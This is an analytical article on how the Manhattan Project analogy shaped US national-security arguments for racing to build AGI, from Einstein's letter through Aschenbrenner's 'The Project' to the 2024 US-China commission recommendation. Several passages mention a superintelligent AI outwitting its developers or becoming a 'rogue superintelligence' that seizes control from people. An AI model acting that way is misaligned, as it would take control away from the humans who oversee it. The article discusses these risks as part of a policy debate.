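# The Manhattan Project analogy in national-security responses to AI danger

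## The Manhattan Project and how historical analogies work

The Manhattan Project was the programme through which the United States, with British help, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Since 2023 it has become a common comparison in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some people who draw the comparison fear what advanced AI might do and want governments to take it as seriously as nuclear weapons. Others want the United States to build advanced AI before China does, and in November 2024 a commission that advises Congress proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. How far the comparison supports such a programme depends partly on what happened between 1939 and 1945, much of which short retellings leave out.

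Two terms recur in the AI half of the comparison. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, so that one system could do the work of a programmer, a lawyer or a chemist about as well as a trained person. Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all of them. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, explain why people often discuss the two together. A human-level machine would still have a computer's speed and memory, which would make it superhuman in many areas from the start. It might also improve its own design repeatedly until it reached superintelligence.

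### Two warnings about a German bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces when neutrons struck them. This process, fission, releases energy and more neutrons. If those neutrons split further nuclei, they start a chain reaction, which could supply power if controlled but would explode if unchecked. The discovery came from Nazi Germany less than a year before the war, and physicists who had fled Hitler were among the first to worry about it.

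One of them, the Hungarian Leo Szilard, helped Albert Einstein write to President Franklin Roosevelt on 2 August 1939. In the *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939), Einstein reported that a chain reaction now looked almost certain. He was much less sure about a bomb, and thought it might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to be brought into a harbour by boat. His evidence about Germany was thin. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments. Einstein asked only for a trusted go-between for the government and the physicists, a secure supply of uranium ore, and some money for university laboratories, possibly from private donors.

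Roosevelt responded to Einstein's letter by forming a committee. *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official history, records that the committee's first outlay was $6,000, in February 1940 (Gosling, 2010). In an interview held by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, one speaker calls it "mythology" that the letter started the bomb programme, as many accounts say, saying that the committee did almost nothing for two years while the important work went on in England.

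In Britain in March 1940, two refugee physicists made the case much more strongly. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) estimated that about a pound of uranium-235, a rare, light form of the metal, could make a bomb as powerful as 1,000 tons of dynamite. (British scientists raised the amount to ten kilograms the next year.) They admitted that they had no information about any German project. But the underlying theory was in print, so Germans might well have had the same idea, and a plant for separating the uranium could be small enough to escape notice. They believed no shelter could protect a population on a large scale, so the best answer to a German bomb was the threat of a similar one. Because separation would take months at best, a country that waited for proof of the German weapon would start too late.

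This argument needs only the possibility of a rival programme, so not knowing whether Germany had one became a reason to hurry rather than wait. Frisch and Peierls also wanted the paper kept secret, in case a rumour gave a German scientist the same idea. They recommended building the bomb as a deterrent. They thought it would kill so many civilians that it might be unsuitable for Britain to use, but that production should begin even if nobody intended to use it offensively.

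The German chemist Paul Harteck had already made a similar case to his own government. According to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, he wrote to the War Office in Berlin in April 1939 that a nuclear explosive would give the country that first used it "an unsurpassable advantage". The War Office backed uranium research five months before Roosevelt heard from Einstein.

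The memorandum led to more than Einstein's letter did. As the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* recounts, the physicist Mark Oliphant passed it to Sir Henry Tizard, who headed a government committee on the science of air warfare, and Tizard had a new committee examine it. Frisch and Peierls could not be members because they were refugees, so they served as consultants. The new committee, code-named MAUD, concluded in a July 1941 report that a bomb was feasible, that existing aircraft could carry it and that it could be ready in about two years. Gosling treats this report as the turning point in the American effort.

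### From a committee to a crash programme

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran Roosevelt's wartime science organisation, took the British findings to the president on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, and to go no further without permission. An American scientific panel reported in November that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, and in January 1942 Roosevelt returned the panel's findings to Bush with a handwritten "OK". By the spring, according to Gosling, the constraint was no longer money but time.

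From then on the work was a crash programme in the usual sense, a state-funded effort with one goal, priority access to resources and a deadline set by fear of a rival. The Army Corps of Engineers took over construction in the summer of 1942 and named its new district after Manhattan, where the district had its first headquarters. On 17 September the Army gave command to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon. Within two days Groves moved to acquire a site in Tennessee and won a higher priority rating for materials. Makhijani (1995), in *“Always” the Target?*, notes that at times the project used more of the top-priority ratings than all other American programmes combined.

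Groves relied on private companies to build and run the plants. The engineering firm Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic separation works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Tennessee Eastman ran it. The chemical company DuPont reluctantly took on the plutonium work after telling Groves that mass production by 1945 was the best case, and unlikely. Because copper was scarce, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind magnets.

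The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion in total. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, compares this with total American war spending of some $300 billion, which makes the bomb a little under 1 per cent of the cost of the war. Levin and Maas estimate that the project took about 0.4 per cent of national income in its peak year. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, also found from the project's personnel records that 125,310 people were working on it at the peak in June 1944. Turnover was high, with a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, leaving in an average month. He therefore estimates that around half a million people, or about one American in 250, worked on the bomb before the war ended. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the weapons, never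 accounted for more than a couple of thousand of them. Most of the rest built or ran factories.

Few of these people knew what they were making, and many found out from the radio after Hiroshima. Groves limited each group's knowledge to its own task. Secrecy also freed him from most of the political bargaining that a project of this size would face in peacetime. When Senator Harry Truman asked to investigate the spending in 1944, the War Department refused. The secrecy failed against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, was passing information to Moscow throughout.

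The programme could absorb money at this rate because the physics was far enough along. Levin and Maas argue that by 1942 scientists had a roadmap that let them divide the problem into parts, such as enrichment, metallurgy and explosives, and put separate teams on each. Ten years earlier, nobody would have known what to spend the money on. They suggest that if the government had devoted 40 per cent of national income to military nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935.

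The science was only "largely understood," though. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942, a day after Groves had told DuPont to start designing and building. Nobody knew which method of producing bomb material would work, so Groves took three of them straight to full-scale plants and mostly skipped the pilot stage. In July 1944 the designers had to abandon their plutonium gun, which would have fired one piece of plutonium into another, because an impurity in reactor-made plutonium would have set it off too early. That left implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, and that summer it seemed unlikely to work.

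### Alsos, Rotblat and the end of the German threat

The German effort, meanwhile, had begun to stall before Groves was appointed. In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe made an error that led the Germans to rule out graphite for their reactors and depend on heavy water, which was scarce and expensive. Szilard had by then persuaded American scientists to stop publishing their results, so the Germans could not learn of the mistake from the journals. According to the Department of Energy, German researchers had become pessimistic about any nuclear weapon by mid-1941, and they made little progress from about 1942.

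The Allies did not know this. A committee overseeing the project warned in August 1943 that a long war might give Germany a usable bomb first. To learn how far the Germans had got, Groves sent an intelligence mission, code-named Alsos, into Europe behind the advancing armies to look for laboratories, documents, uranium and scientists. In November 1944 its members reached the University of Strasbourg and found papers showing that the Germans had not got beyond research. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in any reasonable time. The last doubts ended in April 1945, when Alsos captured most of the German uranium. When Germany surrendered in May, its physicists were still trying to start the kind of chain reaction Fermi had achieved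 two and a half years earlier.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, had joined to stop Hitler from having the only bomb. When it became clear that the Germans had given up on building one, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds at that point. In the *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat also recalls his shock at a dinner in March 1944, when Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing forty years later and vouched for the meaning of the remark but not its exact wording.

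He also gave his colleagues' reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and others feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use it.

Makhijani attributes the project's momentum to senior officials, who had spent so much in secret that they needed something to show for it. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the war economy, warned Roosevelt of "relentless investigation and criticism" if the project failed. Planners had also been thinking about Japan for longer than the scientists knew. At a meeting in May 1943 senior officials favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, as the first bomb's target, partly because the Germans would learn more from a bomb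 that failed to explode. Makhijani calls this evidence fragmentary and the 1943 talk a blue-sky exercise. The war with Japan was itself a reason to continue, since American commanders expected heavy casualties in an invasion. Wellerstein, whom the museum quotes, says the goal gradually changed from a deterrent against Germany, which was all Frisch and Peierls had argued for, to a weapon for striking first.

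The United States tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, then dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, almost four years earlier than American national-security experts had expected, according to the historian Houghton.

### Source, target and mapping

Reasoning by analogy means applying features of a familiar case, the source, to a less familiar one, the target. Matching these features is called mapping. A speaker states some of the matches and implies others simply by choosing that source. Listeners may accept the implied matches without noticing that anyone has made a claim.

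In 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, and the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, likened him to the fascist dictators of the 1930s. The stated similarity was that Nasser, like them, was a strongman who had seized something in defiance of other powers. The comparison also implied that he would keep seizing things until somebody used force. Britain could have been right about the similarity and wrong about the prediction, so checking an analogy means checking separately whether each feature holds in the new case.

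The lesson an analogy offers about AI depends on which part of nuclear history it draws on. A *nuclear analogy* can use anything since 1939, including the 1946 proposals for international control and the decades of deterrence that followed, while the *Manhattan Project analogy* uses only the years up to 1945. The lesson also changes with the cut-off within those years. An account that stops at the end of 1942 describes scientists who warned in time and a government that listened. One that continues to Christmas 1944 also shows the project carrying on its race against Germany after Germany had almost dropped out.

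Anyone who calls for a Manhattan Project for AI is openly claiming that the matter is urgent and deserves a lot of public money. The phrase can also imply that a rival is already ahead. Americans reasonably feared this about Germany in 1942, although the Germans had by then fallen behind. The phrase can also imply that the race has a clear finish line. A bomb either explodes or it does not, and American and British aircraft detected radioactive traces of the first Soviet test within weeks. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute acknowledges that no analogy is perfect and finds some use in this one, but expresses doubt that any state will have a comparable way to tell when a rival has reached superintelligence.

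The same article points out that keeping a nuclear weapon safe comes down to managing people, through locks, treaties and chains of command, whereas the developers of a superintelligent system would also have to manage the system itself, which might outwit them.

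## How warnings about AGI became arguments for a state programme

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence warning that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three companies trying to build AGI. Professors at Chinese universities, a member of the US Congress and a former head of disarmament affairs at the United Nations also signed.

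The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* proposes no policy. Its stated aim was to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, went further in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), calling for early guardrails and institutions, and for international cooperation on the scale of the effort to prevent nuclear war. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes similar proposals. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, suggested an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an equivalent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees nuclear power plants.

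All of these proposals draw on what governments did after 1945. Hendrycks also referred to "the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the creation of the atomic bomb", presumably meaning conversations about its consequences. Szilard, Frisch and Peierls, however, talked in large part about Germany getting the bomb first.

### Karp's "Oppenheimer moment"

Eight weeks later, just after the film *Oppenheimer* reached cinemas, Alexander Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, drew a lesson much closer to theirs in the *New York Times*. Meyer (2023), in *Palantir's Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*, called him the latest of many people to compare AI with nuclear weapons. In *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, Karp (2023) wrote that Americans could either rein in or even halt the most advanced AI, or let experiments continue with a technology that might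 shape this century's politics as nuclear arms shaped the last.

Karp repeated the warnings before he answered them. He mentioned an open letter with more than 33,000 signatures that asked for a six-month pause in AI development, and he quoted an essay in *Time* whose author expected a too-powerful AI to kill every human being. Karp wrote that such concerns are "not unjustified", but the reasons he gave were that software can help to deploy lethal weapons and that joining weapons to increasingly autonomous software carries risks. He was describing weapons that somebody owns and aims, whereas the *Time* author feared an AI that would kill everybody, including its builders.

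If the danger is a weapon, the case for stopping is much weaker, because a rival may build it anyway. Karp called a halt "misguided" and wrote that America's adversaries "will proceed" regardless of what Americans debate. He borrowed the idea that the power to hurt is bargaining power from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy. He also complained that many Silicon Valley engineers would work on advertisements but not on software for the Marines.

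He did call for technical and legal limits on AI's ability to connect itself to power grids, defence networks and air traffic control, so that the machine "remains subordinate to its creator". He also disclosed that Palantir has a stake in the debate, since armies use its software to select targets.

Karp drew on Oppenheimer's remorse as well as his success in building the bomb, including his 1947 remark that the physicists had "known sin". But he ended with the 1939 letter to Roosevelt as a precedent for "swift action now". He wanted closer collaboration between the government and technology companies, which is Palantir's business, and did not propose a state programme to build AGI.

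### Aschenbrenner and "The Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a state programme. He had worked on OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which sought ways to control AI far smarter than people. According to a Fortune (2025) profile, OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He says the real reason was a memo in which he called the company's defences against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI denies this. That June, Aschenbrenner (2024) published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that forecast AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence soon after.

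Leopold Aschenbrenner made the strategic case in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Superintelligence, he argued, would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, a two-year lead would be worth at least twenty years at the old pace. He illustrated the effect of such a gap with the 1991 Gulf War, when by his estimate the American-led coalition was some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

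Aschenbrenner expected the leader in superintelligence to be able to disarm even a nuclear-armed rival without heavy losses. Better sensors could find the rival's submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. This goes well beyond the deterrent that Frisch and Peierls had in mind, because the rival would lose its own ability to deter an attack.

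Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote about what China could do "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI, and did not claim that it was already racing. He judged Chinese models to be at best level with those of second-tier American companies. But he thought China could build faster once it tried, because in ten years it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal the algorithms, which he thought would be trivially easy given the labs' security. He therefore argued, as Frisch and Peierls had about Germany, that the United States should assume "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort".

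Much of the chapter is about safety. Aschenbrenner expected serious trouble controlling superhuman systems and thought that developers might have to stop for six months at a critical moment, or move much of their computing power to safety research. A country with a two-year lead would have time to do this, but one with a two-month lead would "almost certainly race". He called a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building a few more gained little. Cheating on an AI treaty could be decisive if a lead of a few months is enough to win. He wanted Washington to offer China a deal only once it was clear that America would win. China would accept limits in return for a guarantee of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

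*Situational Awareness* describes the programme in its chapter *IV. The Project*. Aschenbrenner wrote that letting a start-up build superintelligence would be like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He predicted that a frightening demonstration of AI, perhaps in hacking or biological weapons, would lead officials in Washington to ask by 2026 or 2027 whether the United States needed an AGI Manhattan Project. By 2028 at the latest, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, the leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

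His history of the bomb emphasises delay. Szilard saw the danger early, other scientists mocked his appeals for secrecy, officials dawdled, and a full-scale effort began only in December 1941. This account supports starting sooner. It ends before the American programme overtook a German one that had already stalled. He used other models for the years after success, including the Quebec Agreement, a secret wartime pact between Roosevelt and Churchill to pool their nuclear work, and the later bargain in which states gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for help with nuclear power.

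His proposal differed from the Manhattan Project in two ways. The companies would stay private and work with the government much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, an arrangement he admitted would be unusually privatised for a weapon of mass destruction. Congress would also know about the project, and the Senate would confirm its senior officials.

Aschenbrenner gave several reasons for putting the government in charge, few of them about speed. He argued that only the state could protect the work from Chinese spies, and that this was almost reason enough. He also argued that elected governments, not chief executives, should command the most powerful weapon in existence, and that companies under commercial pressure would cut corners on safety. He was not confident that officials would do better, and named their competence as perhaps the biggest open question. He still called a government project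 "the only sane one" of the available options.

He nevertheless insisted that his main claim was "descriptive", a forecast of what governments will do. But he also gave advice, writing that if the project is coming anyway, "earlier seems better". *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who worry about AI risk publish, calls the essay performative, arguing that describing a dangerous race as inevitable makes one more likely. Kannegieter (2024), writing for the security-law site Lawfare, questioned an earlier step in the argument, the claim that AGI is imminent, which he thought rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

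### The race argument in five premises

Taken together, Karp and Aschenbrenner supply everything that a case for a national AGI programme needs. It comes to five premises.

1. **AGI will matter strategically as the bomb did.** Karp made this comparison for advanced AI in general. Aschenbrenner made it for AGI, which he placed in a category "more like nukes than the internet".
2. **The first state to have it gains a decisive and lasting advantage.** Aschenbrenner is the clearest source. Those with superintelligence, he wrote, will have "complete dominance" over those without it, and a country a few months behind might never catch up.
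3. **A rival will seek it regardless.** Karp put this most flatly, in the words "They will proceed", though he was writing about military AI. Aschenbrenner offered the AGI version as an assumption to plan on.
4. **The first holder can control it.** Aschenbrenner stated this one openly. He called the control of superhuman AI a "solvable problem", while warning that things could "very easily go off the rails".
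5. **A government crash programme is the way to be first.** This is Aschenbrenner's Project. Karp asked only for a closer partnership.

The second premise is older. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination". People who favour racing usually use milder terms. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and signed the 2023 statement, has written of "robust military superiority".

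A government that accepts only the first premise has a reason to pay attention, and it could respond with a treaty, a regulator or a laboratory of its own. If it also accepts the second and third, that a rival will build AGI anyway and that whoever builds it first will dominate, restraint looks like surrender, because it would only let the rival dominate. The fourth, that a country can control the AGI it builds, gives the government a reason to want to be first, since it would gain nothing from an AGI it could not control.

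The fifth can fail even if the other four hold. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, another reply on the forum, agrees with Aschenbrenner that rising investment will produce AGI and that AGI will be essential to military competition, but denies that the national security state will therefore take over the research. Hendrycks, who organised the 2023 statement, argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper written with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper called for deterrence and international cooperation instead (Fortune, March 2025).

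### From killing everyone to winning

An AI that could kill everyone would have to be extremely capable, so people can easily conclude that it would be extremely useful to whoever had it. That follows only if the owner stays in control of the AI. The same inference mostly works for the bomb because a bomb goes off where its owner sends it, so the more it can destroy, the more its owner can threaten.

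The 2023 statement's single sentence does not specify how AI might cause extinction, so its comparisons to nuclear war and pandemics leave room for two readings. The danger could be like nuclear war, which governments wage against each other with weapons they control, or like a pandemic, which is usually not a weapon and spreads regardless of what governments want. Karp and Aschenbrenner wrote mainly about the first kind of danger. This matters for the conclusion, because a country can hope to win an arms race but has nothing to gain from getting there first if the danger spreads like a pandemic.

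Karp implicitly turns a warning about AGI into an argument for a state programme when he answers a prediction of extinction with a remark about weapons software in the next paragraph. Aschenbrenner made the argument explicitly. He wrote that, on "the historical view", the greatest existential risk from AGI is that people will use it to invent new means of mass death. If so, what matters most is who holds the technology, and getting it first becomes a safety measure.

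He also thought a badly run project might produce "rogue superintelligence" that tried to seize control from people, a danger he had worked on at OpenAI. But he believed that time and effort could solve this problem, and that a long lead would provide the time. He therefore used the risk of losing control, which others cited as a reason not to build such systems, as an argument for being well ahead.

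This is a serious argument, but it depends on the leader using its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner himself described how hard that would be. In one of his scenarios, the safety tests on a new system look ambiguous and officials are considering a three-month delay. Intelligence reports then arrive that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead, and he did not say what the officials should do.

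*Against Aschenbrenner* places this shift in a longer history, using work by the scholar Nathan Sears. Sears distinguished between presenting an extreme threat as a danger to the nation, which justifies extraordinary and often military measures of national defence, and presenting it as a danger to humanity. He argued that the national framing repeatedly prevailed in the twentieth century, and that this is why governments failed to remove dangers such as nuclear weapons. On this account, Aschenbrenner turned a warning about a threat to humanity into one about a threat to the nation. Some of his former colleagues felt the same. Safety researchers told Fortune's reporter that he had repurposed their arguments for caution, and several objected to the hedge fund he launched alongside the essay. By October 2025, the fund managed more than $1.5 billion.

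### What reached Washington

In July 2024, six weeks after Aschenbrenner's essay, The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024) described an executive order that allies of Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, were drafting. The order would have launched a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology, started an immediate review of "burdensome regulations", and created "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries.

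On safety, the draft departed from the Biden administration's order, which used emergency powers to require testing of the next generation of AI systems. The Republican platform had promised to repeal that order. The newspaper's account mentions neither AGI nor any danger of losing control of it. The draft seems to have borrowed only the Manhattan Project's name, and its use of the plural suggests a set of defence programmes more than a race towards a single goal. A person familiar with the work said that staff of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank run by former Trump officials, had been involved. The institute said the document was not its official position, and the campaign pointed to an old statement that only Trump or his authorised staff could announce policy.

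Nothing in that report connects the draft to Aschenbrenner, so the six weeks establish only the order of events. There is better evidence that officials read his essay. Fortune reported that policymakers and national security officials passed it around and that Trump's daughter Ivanka praised it on social media, but no official in Fortune's account credits it with a decision. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, recalled thinking that "some general or national security person" would read it and decide to act. He worried that people who want to race at all costs would use the essay even if Aschenbrenner did not share their view.

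The physicist Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), he argued for hard limits on the computing power that anyone may use to train AI. In a longer 2025 version, retitled *Keep the Future Human*, he wrote that there is "no doubt" that certain military and national security leaders are asking behind closed doors "how do we get this first?" rather than how to avoid the risks of AGI.

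He named no meeting, official or document. The note to the preceding paragraph cites the public report in which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme for AGI in November 2024, and he remarked that it contained surprisingly little justification. A few pages earlier, he wrote that companies want AGI in order to replace workers, and said he could "attest" to how their leaders talk in private. He gave no such assurance about the generals. His claim may well be true, but as presented, it is an inference from how such people can be expected to think.

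Aguirre also said the race has an "unstated assumption" that whichever state builds AGI will be able to control it. This criticism fits the draft order, as far as the newspaper described it, better than it fits Aschenbrenner, who stated and defended the assumption.

Two members of the commission have publicly given their own reasons. Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover", and brought up the space race and the Apollo programme. Jacob Helberg told Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Helberg was then a senior adviser to Karp at Palantir. This tie between the company and the commission does not show that Karp suggested an AGI programme, and his essay had not asked for one.

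The commissioners could have come across the idea elsewhere. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security of American AI labs, credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream, but notes that people in Silicon Valley had been discussing it for years before he wrote about it.

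## The US-China commission's 2024 recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) has twelve members, chosen by party leaders in Congress. Its main job is to tell Congress each year what trade with China means for national security, and it can only advise. One member, Michael Kuiken, worked in Congress for two decades before the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer appointed him. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, he said Congress set up the commission in 2000, while debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization, to monitor what followed. The commission usually holds six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and then publishes about 800 pages of findings and recommendations.

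Kuiken also said that congressional staff spend their days on the most urgent problems, "the alligator closest to the boat", while the commission looks further ahead. Commissioners therefore think it is part of their job to raise ideas before anyone in Congress asks for them.

The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) came out on 19 November, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. According to the report, the commission heard 59 witnesses at six public hearings, received classified and unclassified briefings, and sent members to Taiwan and Japan. It made 32 recommendations and singled out ten as the most important. A Manhattan Project for AGI came first, ahead of a proposal to end duty-free imports of online purchases worth less than $800. All twelve members voted for the report as a whole, so the vote doesn't show whether each of them supported the AGI proposal.

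Kuiken told Axios in February 2025 that he had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, and he later told ChinaTalk that two of them, Cliff Sims and Jacob Helberg, had worked on it with him. The recommendation appears in the report's third chapter, which covers AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries, and draws on a February 2024 hearing on emerging technologies.

### What the commission asked for

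The commission's recommendation, about 130 words long, asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also defined AGI and listed two specific actions.

The USCC's definition of AGI sets two different standards. It first describes systems "as good as or better than human capabilities" in all cognitive domains, which is close to the usual meaning of AGI and would include a system that only equalled people. It then says these systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is nearer to superintelligence. If a company delivered a system that could do the work of a good chemist, a good lawyer and a good programmer, but could not beat the best of them, Congress could not tell from this definition whether the programme had succeeded.

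If Levin and Maas are right that human-level AI would soon become superhuman, it would meet both halves of the definition at nearly the same time, but nobody could use the definition to decide when to stop even then. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper by one of the commission's senior policy analysts, repeats both halves sixteen months later without comment.

The first action was to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress normally funds the government a year at a time, which makes it risky for a company to build something expensive that only the government will buy. With multiyear authority, an agency can commit to purchases over several years, and the company can borrow and build against that commitment. The proposal therefore relies on private companies to do the work. Kuiken told Axios that the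 Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme also consisted of contracts with industry. DuPont and Tennessee Eastman did work on the Manhattan Project under contract, but in plants that the Army paid for and under an Army officer who could overrule them.

The second action was to have the secretary of defense give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government move its orders ahead of other customers' orders under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Suppliers must generally accept rated orders and fill them on time. Most military purchases carry the lower rating, DO. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and the Pentagon keeps DX for the few programmes it considers most urgent. Groves's wartime ratings worked in much the same way.

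A priority rating determines who gets a scarce item first, but it does not increase the supply. Some of the scarcest items in AI also come from abroad. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could not keep up with demand for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory. All three big suppliers of the fast memory that AI chips need had also warned of shortages. A Pentagon rating binds American suppliers, but it does not require a factory in Taiwan to put an American customer first. The category "items in the ecosystem" is also so wide that it could cover chips, transformers, cooling equipment and gas turbines, and if everything on a data-centre site has top priority, the rating no longer helps anyone choose between them.

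The recommendation does not specify a budget, lead agency or deadline. On the day of publication, Tong noted in the Reuters story *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission offered no specific investment strategies. To illustrate how government and companies might work together, Helberg gave her the example of faster permits for data centres, which a government could grant without a Manhattan Project. The recommendation also does not address how to keep an AGI under control once it is built.

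### Where the first mover comes in

The abstract of the USCC's third chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, argues for being first in a single sentence, which states that whichever country leads in key technologies, "particularly those with first mover advantages", will tip the balance of power its way. The abstract does not identify which technologies have such advantages or argue that AGI is one of them, although the recommendation two pages later depends on AGI having them.

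Two examples in the same chapter fit the idea badly. The commission found that China has a large advantage at every stage of the battery supply chain, and it attributed successes of this kind to sustained state support and economies of scale, not to being first. It also cited China's atomic bomb as an early case of Beijing pouring resources into one technology. A national programme called Project 596 produced that bomb in 1964, nineteen years after the first American test. Both examples show that a determined latecomer can catch up or even overtake. The chapter does not discuss whether a short lead in AGI would be more decisive than a lead in batteries.

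Helberg's comment to Reuters about countries that are "first to exploit" rapid technological change can also describe a country that takes a technology somebody else invented and puts it into more factories and weapons. Read this way, his historical argument supports spreading AI quickly at least as much as reaching AGI first.

Kuiken, who wanted America to be the first mover, told Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". The interviewer asked whether the commissioners had considered the view that AGI could be dangerous because humans might lose control of it. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. He added that there were "definitely risks along the way", which people would have to confront and discuss.

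The interviewer had asked whether anybody could own an AGI, but Kuiken answered who should. Karp had responded to the extinction warnings in much the same way. Kuiken may well have thought about control more than a condensed interview shows. Still, he was explaining the commission's first recommendation to Congress, and he described the risk as something to deal with during the race, not as a reason to ask whether to race.

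Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, expected the new administration to accept some regulation as the technology developed and was not worried at that point. He told Axios he would worry more if Americans were "complacent and asleep at the switch" while China pulled ahead.

### Is China racing to build AGI?

The race argument's third premise is that a rival will seek AGI whatever the United States does. Helberg told Tong that "China is racing towards AGI," and the story included no response from anyone who disagreed.

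A journalist who went through the 793-page report on the day it came out found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. In the chapter's main findings, the USCC judged that China was having "mixed success" in AI, that the United States led in models and total computing power, and that America and its partners had the advantage in advanced chips. In its view, Beijing was pursuing AI for economic growth, military modernisation, self-sufficiency and preparation for a possible conflict over Taiwan. These findings do not describe an AGI race, since a government could want very good AI for all of these reasons without trying to build AGI.

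The journalist also pointed to China's national AI plan of 2017, which aims for world leadership by 2030. The plan measures leadership partly by the size of the industry, and its target for that looked like ordinary growth. Another comparison was with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. New intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four and the Americans had dozens.

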